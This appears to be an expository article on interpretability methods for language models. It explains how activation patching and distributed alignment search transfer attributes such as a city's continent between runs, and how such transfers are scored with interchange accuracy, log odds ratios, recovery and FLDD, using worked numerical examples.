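# Patching Learned Subspaces to Transfer an Attribute Between Language-Model Runs, and How the Transfer Is Scored

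## What it means to patch an attribute from one run into another

In activation patching, researchers run a neural network on one input, replace some of its internal numbers with those it computed on a different input, and see how the output changes. With language models, the aim is often to find where the model stores an attribute, which is a property of the thing a text is about, such as the continent of a city or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The same internal numbers carry many attributes at once, so copying all of them transfers those attributes together. Researchers therefore train a procedure to find a smaller part of the internal state, copy only that part, and check whether one attribute changes while the others stay the same.

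The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether a successful transfer shows that the model itself stores the attribute in the patched part and uses it.

### Activations, the residual stream and logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training.

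Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the two parts of a standard transformer layer: an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at a given position after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

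$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the contributions of the attention module and the perceptron in layer $k$. The running total of these vectors is the residual stream. In Llama2-7B, it has 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 32 layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next. After "Paris is in the continent of", "Europe" should have the highest logit.

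Attention in these models only runs backwards, from a token to the ones before it. The vector at "Paris" therefore cannot depend on the words that follow, whether they concern the city's continent, its country or its language. Any information the model later uses from that position must already be in the vector or be derivable from it, so it makes sense that one vector carries several attributes.

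### One whole-state patch, step by step

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods that try to separate attributes, supply the standard example. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". The base run is the run that researchers change, and the source run is the one they copy from. (Some papers call the source input the "counterfactual" input.)

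They also have to choose a site, meaning a layer and a token position. Huang and colleagues use the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, where the model has likely gathered its information about the city. For city attributes, they chose layer 16.

1. Run the model on the source prompt. After layer 16, save the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at the last token of "Tokyo". The model's prediction for the next word of this prompt plays no part.
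2. Run the model on the base prompt and check that it outputs "Europe".
3. Run the base prompt again. After layer 16, overwrite the residual stream at the "is" of "Par-is" with the saved numbers.
4. Let the other sixteen layers run as usual and look at the output.

This is whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the site with the one from the source run and requires no learning beforehand. If the output is now "Asia", those 4,096 numbers included information about Tokyo's continent.

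Unlike typing "Tokyo" in place of "Paris", the patch leaves traces of Paris that its effect has to outweigh. The token "Par" keeps its old vector, and in the first sixteen layers the words after the city's name have already received information from the original state at "is".

If the base prompt is changed to "People in Paris speak" while the source and site stay the same, the model should output "French" without a patch. If the patch has replaced Paris's state with Tokyo's, the output will be "Japanese". The whole-state patch therefore transferred the continent only because it transferred the city. Getting "Asia" on the first prompt is not evidence that anyone has isolated the continent within the state, which would require a more selective patch.

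### Copying only a part

Copying only some of the 4,096 numbers may not isolate an attribute, because each number tends to respond to several unrelated things and an attribute tends to be spread over many numbers. Researchers get more freedom by choosing directions instead. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number in the vector, and the weighted sum measures how far the vector extends in that direction. All the points reachable by combining a few directions form a linear subspace, and the number of independent directions is its rank. For example, a tabletop extended without end is a subspace of rank two if the origin is on the table.

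Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part of the vector that lies inside the subspace. For example, if a pencil slants up from a table and a lamp is straight above, the pencil's shadow is its projection onto the tabletop. The shadow leaves out the pencil's height, which lies along the one direction at right angles to the table. The set of all directions at right angles to a subspace is its orthogonal complement. Any vector splits in exactly one way into a part inside the subspace and a part inside the complement.

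A subspace patch takes the first part from the source run and the second from the base run. If the rows of a matrix $W$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, then $W^\top W$ is the projection, and Huang and colleagues write the patched state as

$$h_{\text{patched}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

In a three-dimensional example, the base state is (2, 1, 5), the source state is (9, 2, 1), and the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The base state's component along that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the source state's is 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7. The patch raises the base's component from 2 to 7 by adding five times the direction, which gives (5, 5, 5). The result matches the source along the chosen direction and the base along every direction perpendicular to it, although its first two coordinates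 match neither run.

The rank can range from zero, where the patch does nothing, to full rank, where it replaces the whole state. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a study of grammar, patches a single direction, while Huang and colleagues tried ranks from 32 to 2,048. Training adjusts the directions by gradient descent until the patched model gives the intended answer.

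### Which answer is the intended one

Both that training and judging its result require deciding what the patched model should output. Researchers specify this with a high-level causal model, a small set of variables with rules for how each depends on the others. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that includes the city task, gives a causal model for that task. The causal model extracts the city and the requested attribute from a prompt. It then looks up the city's continent, country and language, stores them in three separate variables, and outputs the one the prompt calls for.

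On a model this small anyone can carry out the swap by hand. Run it on the Paris prompt, set the continent variable to the value it takes for Tokyo, leave everything else alone, and note the output. That output is the counterfactual answer. It depends on the prompt as well as on the variable:

| Base prompt | Continent from Tokyo | Language from Tokyo | Everything from Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Asia | Europe | Asia |
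| People in Paris speak | French | Japanese | Japanese |

For this task, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) states that a patch on an attribute the prompt is not about should leave the output unchanged. Half the test of a continent patch is therefore whether it has no effect when the prompt is about a different attribute.

Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs whose output is the counterfactual answer. The underlying idea, formalized in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), is to treat the language model as a second, very detailed causal model, perform the matching swap in both models, and count how often their outputs agree.

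The measure quantifies how imprecise whole-state patching is. Mueller and colleagues balance their test so that half the base prompts are about the patched attribute and half are about another one. A patch that transfers everything should get roughly the first half right and the second half wrong, and a patch that transfers nothing should do the reverse. When the patched attribute was the continent, whole-state patches scored 48% on Gemma-2 and 53% on Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. Patches on a learned subspace scored 75% on both models.

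The high-level model is a hypothesis, and an output that is correct under one model can be wrong under another. The model that Mueller and colleagues use has no rule connecting country to continent, so a patch that changes the country of Paris from France to Japan should leave its continent as Europe. Someone who suspected that language models infer the continent from the country would add that rule and count "Europe" as a failure.

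### Three claims that a transfer might support

Suppose a continent patch gives the counterfactual answer for one pair of cities after another. There are three things one might want to conclude:

- The information is present at the site.
- Changing the information at the site can alter the output.
- The model normally uses the information at the site, when nobody is patching anything.

Showing that activations contain information about an attribute doesn't require a patch. The usual test is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on layer 7 of Llama2-7B and tested them on cities that were not in the training data. The probes got the continent right 96% of the time, the country 78% and the language 60%. A linear classifier can therefore extract much of this information, but that doesn't show that any later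 layer does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, emphasize this difference between what an outsider can decode from a state and what the rest of the network extracts from it.

Experiments have found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what patching changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could recover the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens flipped the prediction even though probes could recover little about the count there, so a weak probe result does not show that a site has no causal effect.

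A successful patch directly establishes the second claim, since the researcher changed the state and the output changed with it. It also supports the first. The patched part is the only thing copied from the source run into the base run, so if the output matches the source city's continent across many cities, that part must have carried information about continents.

People usually care most about the third claim, but a patch is much weaker evidence for it. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance (changing this part affects the behaviour) from causal role (what the part does in the computation), using an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region makes the birds' singing break down at once, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden intervention had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect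 was a poor guide to what the region itself contributed. A patch is also a sudden intervention, and it may change something that later layers respond to even if the attribute reaches the output by another route in ordinary runs.

Papers do not always distinguish the second claim from the third. Interchange accuracy measures how often outputs agree under patching, on the kinds of input the researchers chose, but *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high accuracy to mean that the model faithfully implements the causal hypothesis.

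*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models follow conditional rules in a prompt, shows how much that choice of inputs matters. A learned subspace switched the output between "dog" and "cat" in every held-out test, even at rank one. The same subspace switched the output between "fox" and "owl" in at most 1.3% of cases in any of the models. It therefore does not hold a general choice between the two branches of the rule, although the perfect score on "dog" and "cat" had seemed to show that it did. It may still be part of how the models normally handle those two words.

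## Learning the subspace by gradient descent

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), the usual way to find such a subspace. DAS starts with a random subspace and patches it in many pairs of runs. After each batch, an optimizer rotates the subspace slightly to make the patched model more likely to give the counterfactual answer.

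### The patch and its directions

Call the base run's state at the site $h_b$ and the source run's state $h_s$, and put the $k$ chosen directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $P$. As before, the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other (in a word, they are orthonormal). In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the patched state is

$$h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

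This is the earlier formula with $W = P^\top$, rearranged to show that the patch takes the part of the difference between the runs that lies in the subspace and adds it to the base state.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, with $h_b = (1, 3)$ and $h_s = (5, 2)$, and let $P$ be the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base state's projection onto that direction is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0, and the source state's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. The difference is 1.6, so the patch adds 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28) to the base state. The patched state is (1.96, 4.28).

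The orthogonal direction is (0.8, −0.6). The base state's component along it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0, and the patched state's is 0.8 × 1.96 − 0.6 × 4.28 = −1.0. The patch leaves this component unchanged, and the source state's component, 2.8, does not affect it.

### What training changes

Whether (0.6, 0.8) is a good direction depends on what the rest of the network does with the state. Suppose the rest of this toy network subtracts the second number from the first to get the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. The log odds are then −2 in the base run and 3 in the source run, so each run favors its own answer. After the patch they are 1.96 − 4.28 = −2.32, which is slightly further from the source run's value than before the patch.

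DAS measures how bad this is with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the patched model gives to the counterfactual answer $y^*$, averaged over $N$ training pairs:

$$L(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_P\left(y_i^* \mid b_i, s_i\right)$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs of pair $i$, and $p_P$ is the patched model's output. In the toy network, log odds of −2.32 mean a probability of 9% for the source's answer and a loss of 2.41. If the direction were (1, 0) instead, the patched state would be (5, 3), the log odds would be 2, the probability 88% and the loss 0.13. Gradient descent gets from the first direction to the second in small steps, at each one calculating how a slight turn would change the loss and turning the direction so that the loss falls. It would continue past (1, 0), because cross-entropy keeps falling as the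 odds of the source's answer grow. This affects the size of the learned effect.

In this toy case, the change in log odds is how much the runs differ along the direction multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), this is 1.6 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.32. Patching along a direction therefore has no effect if the runs don't differ along it or the output doesn't respond to it.

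Gradient descent cannot optimize interchange accuracy directly. This metric counts right and wrong answers, so a very small rotation of the subspace usually leaves the accuracy unchanged, whereas the loss changes with every change in probability. Researchers therefore train with the loss and report the accuracy.

Training changes only the directions, while the language model's weights and the high-level causal model that supplies the counterfactual answers stay frozen. The gradient passes backwards through all the layers between the output and the site, which is how the second factor, the output's response, influences the choice of $P$.

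### Keeping the directions orthonormal

An ordinary gradient step would change the lengths of the directions as well as their angles, and with the wrong length, the formula no longer copies the source's projection. For example, doubling (0.6, 0.8) to (1.2, 1.6) would make the formula move the base state's projection from 3.0 to 9.4, well past the source's 4.6. The optimizer could then lower the loss by amplifying the difference between the runs.

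Geiger and colleagues prevent this with a tool from the machine-learning library PyTorch. The optimizer adjusts an unconstrained set of numbers, and the tool converts them into an orthogonal matrix before each use. In two dimensions, this amounts to training an angle θ and using the direction (cos θ, sin θ), which has length one for every θ.

The original version uses a full rotation matrix $R$, with as many rows as the state has numbers. It rotates both states, replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base state with the source's, and rotates the result back. This is equivalent to the formula above if the columns of $P$ are the first $k$ rows of $R$. The remaining rows don't need to be learned, because they only keep the rest of the base state unchanged, and any other orthonormal basis for their span would do the same.

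Geiger and colleagues note that a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional state requires about 512 × 2 numbers (roughly a thousand) instead of 512 × 512 (roughly 262,000). When Huang and colleagues trained only the $k$ directions on Llama2-7B, 1,000 training examples took about 50 seconds on one graphics processor at rank 128.

### How researchers run it now

Some recent training runs are very small. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models guess what a drug does from parts of its name, trained one direction per layer in OLMo-3-7B. Each pass used 1,024 freshly sampled pairs and 256 updates.

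Studies use different losses to train the subspace. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked for a subspace that determines whether a model labels a sentence such as "The wit is dry" as metaphoric or literal. They minimized the logit of the original label minus the logit of the intended one, rather than cross-entropy, for 1,000 steps. They patched from literal sentences into metaphorical ones on even steps and in the opposite direction on odd steps, so that the subspace had to work both ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, patching a rank-16 subspace at the sentence's full stop flipped the label in 79% of test cases. Other researchers train the subspace so that the patched model matches the source run's whole output distribution.

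Answers that span several tokens also require a change to the loss. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), which studies arithmetic on numbers given as text or images, sums it over all the tokens of the counterfactual answer. It also starts training from a random subspace within the span that accounts for 90% of the variation in the activations, instead of one drawn from the whole state.

Gradient descent doesn't determine where to patch or how many directions to use. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* deals with location by training a separate direction for every layer and every position in its sentence templates. Another method, HyperDAS, automates the choice of token position. Researchers typically choose the number of directions by trying a few values and comparing the results. *Beyond the Readout* tried 16, 22 and 32.

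### What patching neurons had missed

Before DAS, researchers looked for variables in groups of individual neurons (single numbers in the state), trying one group after another. Geiger and colleagues show how this search can fail, using a network with two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The hidden layer rotates the input by 20 degrees, and the output is true if the two hidden values add to more than 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 when only q is true, so the output is false, and 0.60 and 1.28 when both are true, so the output is true.

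If the first neuron stood for p, copying its value from the second run into the first should make the output true. But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output stays false. A researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that the network has no separate variable for p. Undoing the 20-degree rotation before the swap makes the two coordinates exactly p and q, and every swap then gives the right answer.

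In the main 2023 experiment, the researchers looked for the same thing in a network with learned weights. The task was hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of objects and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. They represented each object by a random vector and trained a three-layer network until it solved the task perfectly, including on vectors it had not seen.

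The researchers hypothesized that the network computes whether the left pair and the right pair are each equal, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is (A, B, C, C) and the source input is (D, D, E, F). Copying the left pair's equality value from source to base makes both pairs count as equal, so the counterfactual answer is true. The researchers generated 640,000 training examples of this kind. They also tested two other hypotheses, one with a variable only for the left pair's equality and one with a variable for the identity of the first object.

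The best interchange accuracies in the first layer were as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

| Variables in the hypothesis | DAS | Best group of neurons found by search | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

DAS found a variable for each equality in the first layer, spread across the neurons. Patching neurons would have suggested that the network had no clear variable for either. With only one rotated dimension per variable, accuracy in this 16-neuron layer was 0.88. Accuracy for both equalities was at most 0.67 in the second layer and close to chance in the third.

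The comparison is somewhat biased toward DAS. The scores are for training data and come from the best of three runs. The search over neurons considered only blocks of adjacent neurons, so a better search might have narrowed the gap.

A subspace that appears to carry "the left pair is equal" might instead carry the identities of the two objects, which later layers then compare. To check, the researchers held the learned subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to look for the identity of the first object. This second rotation scored 0.51 at best, so the subspace seems to carry the relation itself.

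The same check gave a different result on BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a subspace that apparently represented whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that subspace recovered word identities with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The subspace therefore mostly encoded the identities of the two words, and the perfect score was not enough to show that it represented the relation between them.

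They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because a large enough random network contains some directions that happen to work.

### Boundless DAS and the price task

The rank still had to be found by trial and error. For a state of 1,024 numbers, finding the best rank would in principle take 1,024 separate training runs. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which adjusts the rank during training.

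A rank is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot change it a little at a time. Boundless DAS gets around this by copying each rotated dimension partially. Dimension $j$ has a mask value $M_j$ between zero and one, and its patched value is $(1 - M_j)$ times the base's value plus $M_j$ times the source's. Two boundaries, $b_1$ and $b_2$, determine the mask:

$$M_j = \sigma\left(\frac{j - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\left(\frac{b_2 - j}{\beta}\right)$$

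The function σ maps any number to a value between zero and one, so the mask is close to one between the boundaries and close to zero outside them. The temperature β sets how gradual the transition is. With boundaries at 0 and 400 and β = 50, the mask is 0.88 at dimension 300 and 0.12 at dimension 500. Moving the boundary slightly then changes how much of each dimension gets copied, so the gradient of the loss can indicate which way to move it. At β = 0.1, the two mask values are practically one and zero.

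Wu and colleagues lowered β from 50 to 0.1 during training (annealing). For the final test, they rounded every mask value to zero or one, which gives an ordinary subspace patch with a learned rank. This method again requires training the whole rotation, because any dimension might end up inside the boundaries. The rotation has 16.8 million parameters for a state of 4,096 numbers.

They applied it to Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, say, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four hypotheses about how it did this:

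- It checks whether the price is above the lower limit, and this check is a separate variable.
- It makes that check and another for the upper limit, and each is a separate variable.
- It computes the midpoint of the range and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- It represents the range as a single unit and compares the price with that.

All four hypotheses give the right answer on every prompt, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish between them, but patches can. For example, one base prompt has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, so the answer is no. The source prompt has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50, which is above the lower limit. Under the first hypothesis, copying the result of the lower-limit check from the source run into the base run should change the base prompt's answer to yes.

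The researchers trained on 20,000 such examples at each of several token positions in seven layers. The best interchange accuracies were 0.90 for the single check and 0.86 for the two checks, against 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for the range as a unit. Relative to a random rotation, the gap is wider, because the first two hypotheses would score about 0.50 and the last two about 0.60, since their counterfactual answers are less evenly split between yes and no. The checks were clearest around layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, and again at the final token in later layers. At the layer-10 site, replacing the learned rotation with a random one cut the accuracy for the two-check hypothesis from 0.83 to 0.53.

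When training succeeded, each variable took up only 5–10% of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. The alignments also still worked when the prompts changed. A subspace trained on one price range scored 0.95 on another, and subspaces trained with "yes" and "no" as the answers scored 0.83 when the answers were "True" and "False".

As a control, they ran the method on a model of the same design with random weights. Accuracy on the original prompts was as high as 69% at some positions, close to the 66% from always giving the most common answer. On the changed prompts, the same subspaces scored 0%. Results on the changed prompts are therefore better evidence for the two checks than accuracy on the original prompts. Even so, the experiment only ranked four hypotheses that people had thought of, and Alpaca might follow a fifth that gives the same results as the two checks on most patches.

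Alpaca is far behind current models, but researchers still use the method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses annealed masks to avoid a manual search over ranks. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) uses a variant without boundaries, in which training assigns each rotated dimension to one of several variables or to none.

Learning the rank doesn't guarantee a useful subspace. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search two versions of a model for the digit carried between columns in addition. The learned subspaces took up 52% and 51% of a 4,096-dimensional state. On 64 held-out pairs, patching them produced the exact counterfactual answer 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. So even a large learned subspace may not contain the variable in a form that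 a linear patch can move.

### Masks over individual neurons

Differential binary masking omits the rotation and learns only the mask. Each neuron's mask value sets the share of its patched value that comes from the source run, with the rest coming from the base run. As in Boundless DAS, annealing pushes the mask values towards zero or one. The loss is again cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer, and Huang and colleagues add a penalty that favours masks with fewer neurons.

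Unlike the 2023 search, a mask can combine any neurons, adjacent or not. But the columns of $P$ must be coordinate axes. In the two-number example, a mask that selects one neuron can produce (5, 3) or (1, 2), but not (1.96, 4.28).

For large language models, this lowers accuracy less than the equality experiment would suggest. In the city task of Mueller and colleagues, masks for the continent had an interchange accuracy, averaged over layers, of 66% on Gemma-2 and 68% on Llama-3.1, compared with 75% on both for DAS. In one multiple-choice task, the mask for the answer did better than DAS in Gemma-2's best layer (99% against 94%) but worse on average over layers (82% against 88%). Attributes seem to be spread over directions that don't line up with neurons, but a well-chosen set of neurons often captures a good part of an attribute.

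### Choosing a subspace without running the patch

Older methods for choosing $P$ use only the activations and take less compute. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, compared several of them at rank one. In one task, the model has to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are".

- Difference of means: average the states for the singular sentences and for the plural ones, and use the direction from one average to the other.
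- Linear probe: train a linear classifier to tell singular from plural, and use its weights as the direction.
- Principal component analysis (PCA): ignore the labels, and use the direction along which the states vary most.

Huang and colleagues include an adversarial probe, which can find subspaces of higher rank. Training fits a classifier to predict the attribute from a state with a subspace removed, while adjusting the subspace to make the classifier's predictions as bad as possible. If the classifier can no longer recover the continent, the removed subspace must have held most of the linearly readable information about it, and that subspace becomes $P$.

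Tanyel and Ayvaz argue for dividing these methods by what they are fitted to, rather than into "supervised" (probes and DAS) and "unsupervised" (PCA), as researchers often do. A probe is trained on labels, but like PCA it is fitted to the states, whereas DAS is fitted to the effect of the patch. In the toy network, methods fitted only to activations can find a direction along which the runs differ, but they don't measure how the output responds to it.

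The results for cities in Llama2-7B fit this account. The table gives averages over six attributes, for cities that were not in the training data:

| Method | Target attribute changed as intended | Other attributes stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 42% | 35% |
| Adversarial probe | 46% | 52% |
| Mask over neurons | 61% | 53% |
| DAS | 73% | 51% |

Huang and colleagues used a classifier to decide which PCA components to patch. The two methods that train on the patch's effect change the target attribute much more often than the adversarial probe does, but they are no better at leaving the other attributes unchanged. This is as expected, since their loss only rewards the intended change. Multi-task DAS adds a loss term for the other attributes.

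DAS's advantage in changing the output is even clearer in CausalGym, which scores each method by the average shift in log odds towards the source's answer, using the best position in each layer. On Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, DAS scored 9.95, the linear probe 3.42, the difference of means 2.91, PCA 1.81 and a random direction 0.01.

Arora and colleagues then replaced the answers with arbitrary words, so that the patch had to make the model produce "dog" or "give" instead of a grammatical continuation. Neither word has any connection to the number of the subject, but DAS could still make the model produce them. After they subtracted each method's score on this control from its original score, the probe scored highest at 3.79, followed by the difference of means at 2.85 and DAS at 2.48. They conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during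 training.

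## How a transfer is scored

Researchers score patches in several ways, and a method can come first on one score and third on another, as DAS did in CausalGym. Most of the scores start from the log odds, which are the logit $o$ of the source's answer $y_s$ minus the logit of the base's answer $y_b$:

$$z = o_{y_s} - o_{y_b}$$

If $z$ is positive, the model prefers the source's answer. Take an invented pair in which the base is "The author near the senators" and the source is "The authors near the senators". Suppose the log odds of "are" over "is" are −4 for the base and +4 for the source, so that the model favors the right verb by about 55 to 1 each time. Replacing the whole base input $x_b$ with the source input $x_s$ then moves $z$ by 8. Tanyel and Ayvaz call this the total effect of the input:

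$$T = z(x_s) - z(x_b) = 4 - (-4) = 8$$

Suppose someone tries three patches from the source run into the base run. The first moves the log odds to −0.5, the second to +1 and the third to +12.

### Counting changed answers

Interchange accuracy compares the patched model's output $\hat{y}_i$ on each of $N$ test pairs with the counterfactual answer $y_i^*$:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^*\right]$$

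The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise, so accuracy depends only on the sign of the log odds. The patch that reaches −0.5 scores 0, although it cuts the odds against "are" from 55:1 to less than 2:1. The patches that reach +1 and +12 both score 1, although the first brings the odds in favor of "are" to about 3:1 and the second to about 160,000:1.

Accuracy can miss differences between real patches too. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state patching just before the output, counting each task in each model as one case. In 1,103 cases, DAS moved the log odds further. In 317 of those, both methods got every test pair right, so their accuracy was the same.

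Accuracy measures what a user would notice. If "is" and "are" are the only plausible words, the probability of "are" is 98.2% at a logit difference of +4 and 99.9994% at +12, so the increase barely changes the text. Accuracy also works when the counterfactual answer is neither the base's answer nor the source's, as long as the high-level causal model specifies that answer.

Accuracies on the same task may still not be comparable, because studies differ in what they count as a match. Tanyel and Ayvaz require only that the patched model prefer the source's answer to the base's. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) use a stricter test in *PLOT*, a method for finding sites without gradient descent. On multiple-choice questions, the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary must be the right letter, ignoring spaces and capitalization. They report that Mueller and colleagues accept any output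 that contains the letter after a space, including longer outputs, and they consider this too lax.

### Measuring how far the answer moved

CausalGym's log odds ratio measures the shift itself. If $p$ is the model's probability for a word after the base input and $p'$ its probability with the patch, Arora and colleagues define the score as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b)}{p(y_s)} \cdot \frac{p'(y_s)}{p'(y_b)}\right) = z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}$$

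The three patches score 3.5, 5 and 16. Partial progress counts, and there is no upper limit.

A shift of 3.5 is nearly half the total effect here, but if $T$ were 20 it would be less than a fifth. Arora and colleagues average the raw shifts over tasks, so a task on which the model is very confident can affect the average more than one on which it is unsure. The score also depends on only two words, so the log odds ratio can be positive even when a patch damages the state so badly that the model outputs something unrelated. This happens if the probability of "is" has fallen by a larger factor than that of "are".

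Dividing the shift by the total effect gives the share recovered:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}}{T}$$

This share is 0% if the patch does nothing and 100% if it moves the log odds as far as replacing the input would. The three patches recover 44%, 63% and 200%. A low share doesn't necessarily mean the patch failed, because the relevant information may be in several places. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz used two movie reviews that differ in an adjective and a verb. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the whole state at either word alone moved the log odds about half as far as patching the entire layer.

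Recovery becomes unstable when $T$ is near zero. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore average the shifts and the total effects separately before dividing, and they leave out cases where $T$ is not clearly positive. The source input's answer also has to be the counterfactual answer. In the city example, "Tokyo is a large city" would not work as a source, because its next word is not "Asia".

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, study a task where $T$ cannot be the denominator. GPT-2 Small completes "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". The source sentence only swaps the first two names, so the right answer is still "Mary" and the total effect $T$ should be close to zero. But GPT-2 Small uses the position of the repeated name to avoid predicting that name. If a patch copies only this position signal from the source run, the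 model should avoid "Mary" and output "John".

Their measure, the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD), therefore divides by the base run's own preference. Let $d$ be the logit of the base's answer minus the logit of the answer the patch should produce, which is $-z$ in the invented pair. Then

$$\text{FLDD} = \frac{d_{\text{base}} - d_{\text{patched}}}{d_{\text{base}}}$$

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch has not changed the logit difference. At 100%, the two answers are equally likely, and above that the model prefers the intended one. A negative value means that the patch has strengthened the original answer. In the invented pair, the denominator is 4 instead of 8, so every FLDD is twice the recovery. The patch that reaches −0.5 has an FLDD of 88%, which a reader could mistake for near-complete success by taking it as a share of $T$.

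Makelov and colleagues report average FLDD and accuracy side by side:

| What they patched in GPT-2 Small | Average FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One learned direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The direction that most shifts later attention between the names | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

They prefer FLDD because several components often contribute to the same signal, so a patch to one of them may have an effect without changing the answer. But an average FLDD above 100% does not mean that most answers changed, as the second row shows. A minority of pairs may have shifted by a large amount, or a third word may have become the model's answer. Pairs with a small $d_{\text{base}}$, where the two answers scored almost equally before the patch, can also dominate the average. A shift of 2 gives an FLDD of 50% if $d_{\text{base}}$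 is 4, and 2,000% if it is 0.1.

### Distance from a predicted value

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, MIB, uses accuracy for every task except the sentences about Mary and John. Four attention heads in GPT-2 Small make the repeated name less likely, using one signal for its position and another for its identity. Mueller and colleagues patched these heads and fitted a linear rule to the results:

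$$d = 0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,K$$

Here $d$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". $P$ stands for the position signal and $K$ for the identity signal, and each is 1 normally and −1 if a patch has reversed it. The rule predicts 2.82 without a patch and −1.19 with the position reversed, which changes the answer to "John". With only the identity reversed it predicts 1.29, so the answer should still be "Mary", but by a smaller margin. Accuracy would count a patch that does nothing as correct here. The benchmark therefore takes the squared distance between the patched model's logit difference and the predicted one, averaged over pairs:

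$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(d_i^{\text{patched}} - d_i^{\text{predicted}}\right)^2$$

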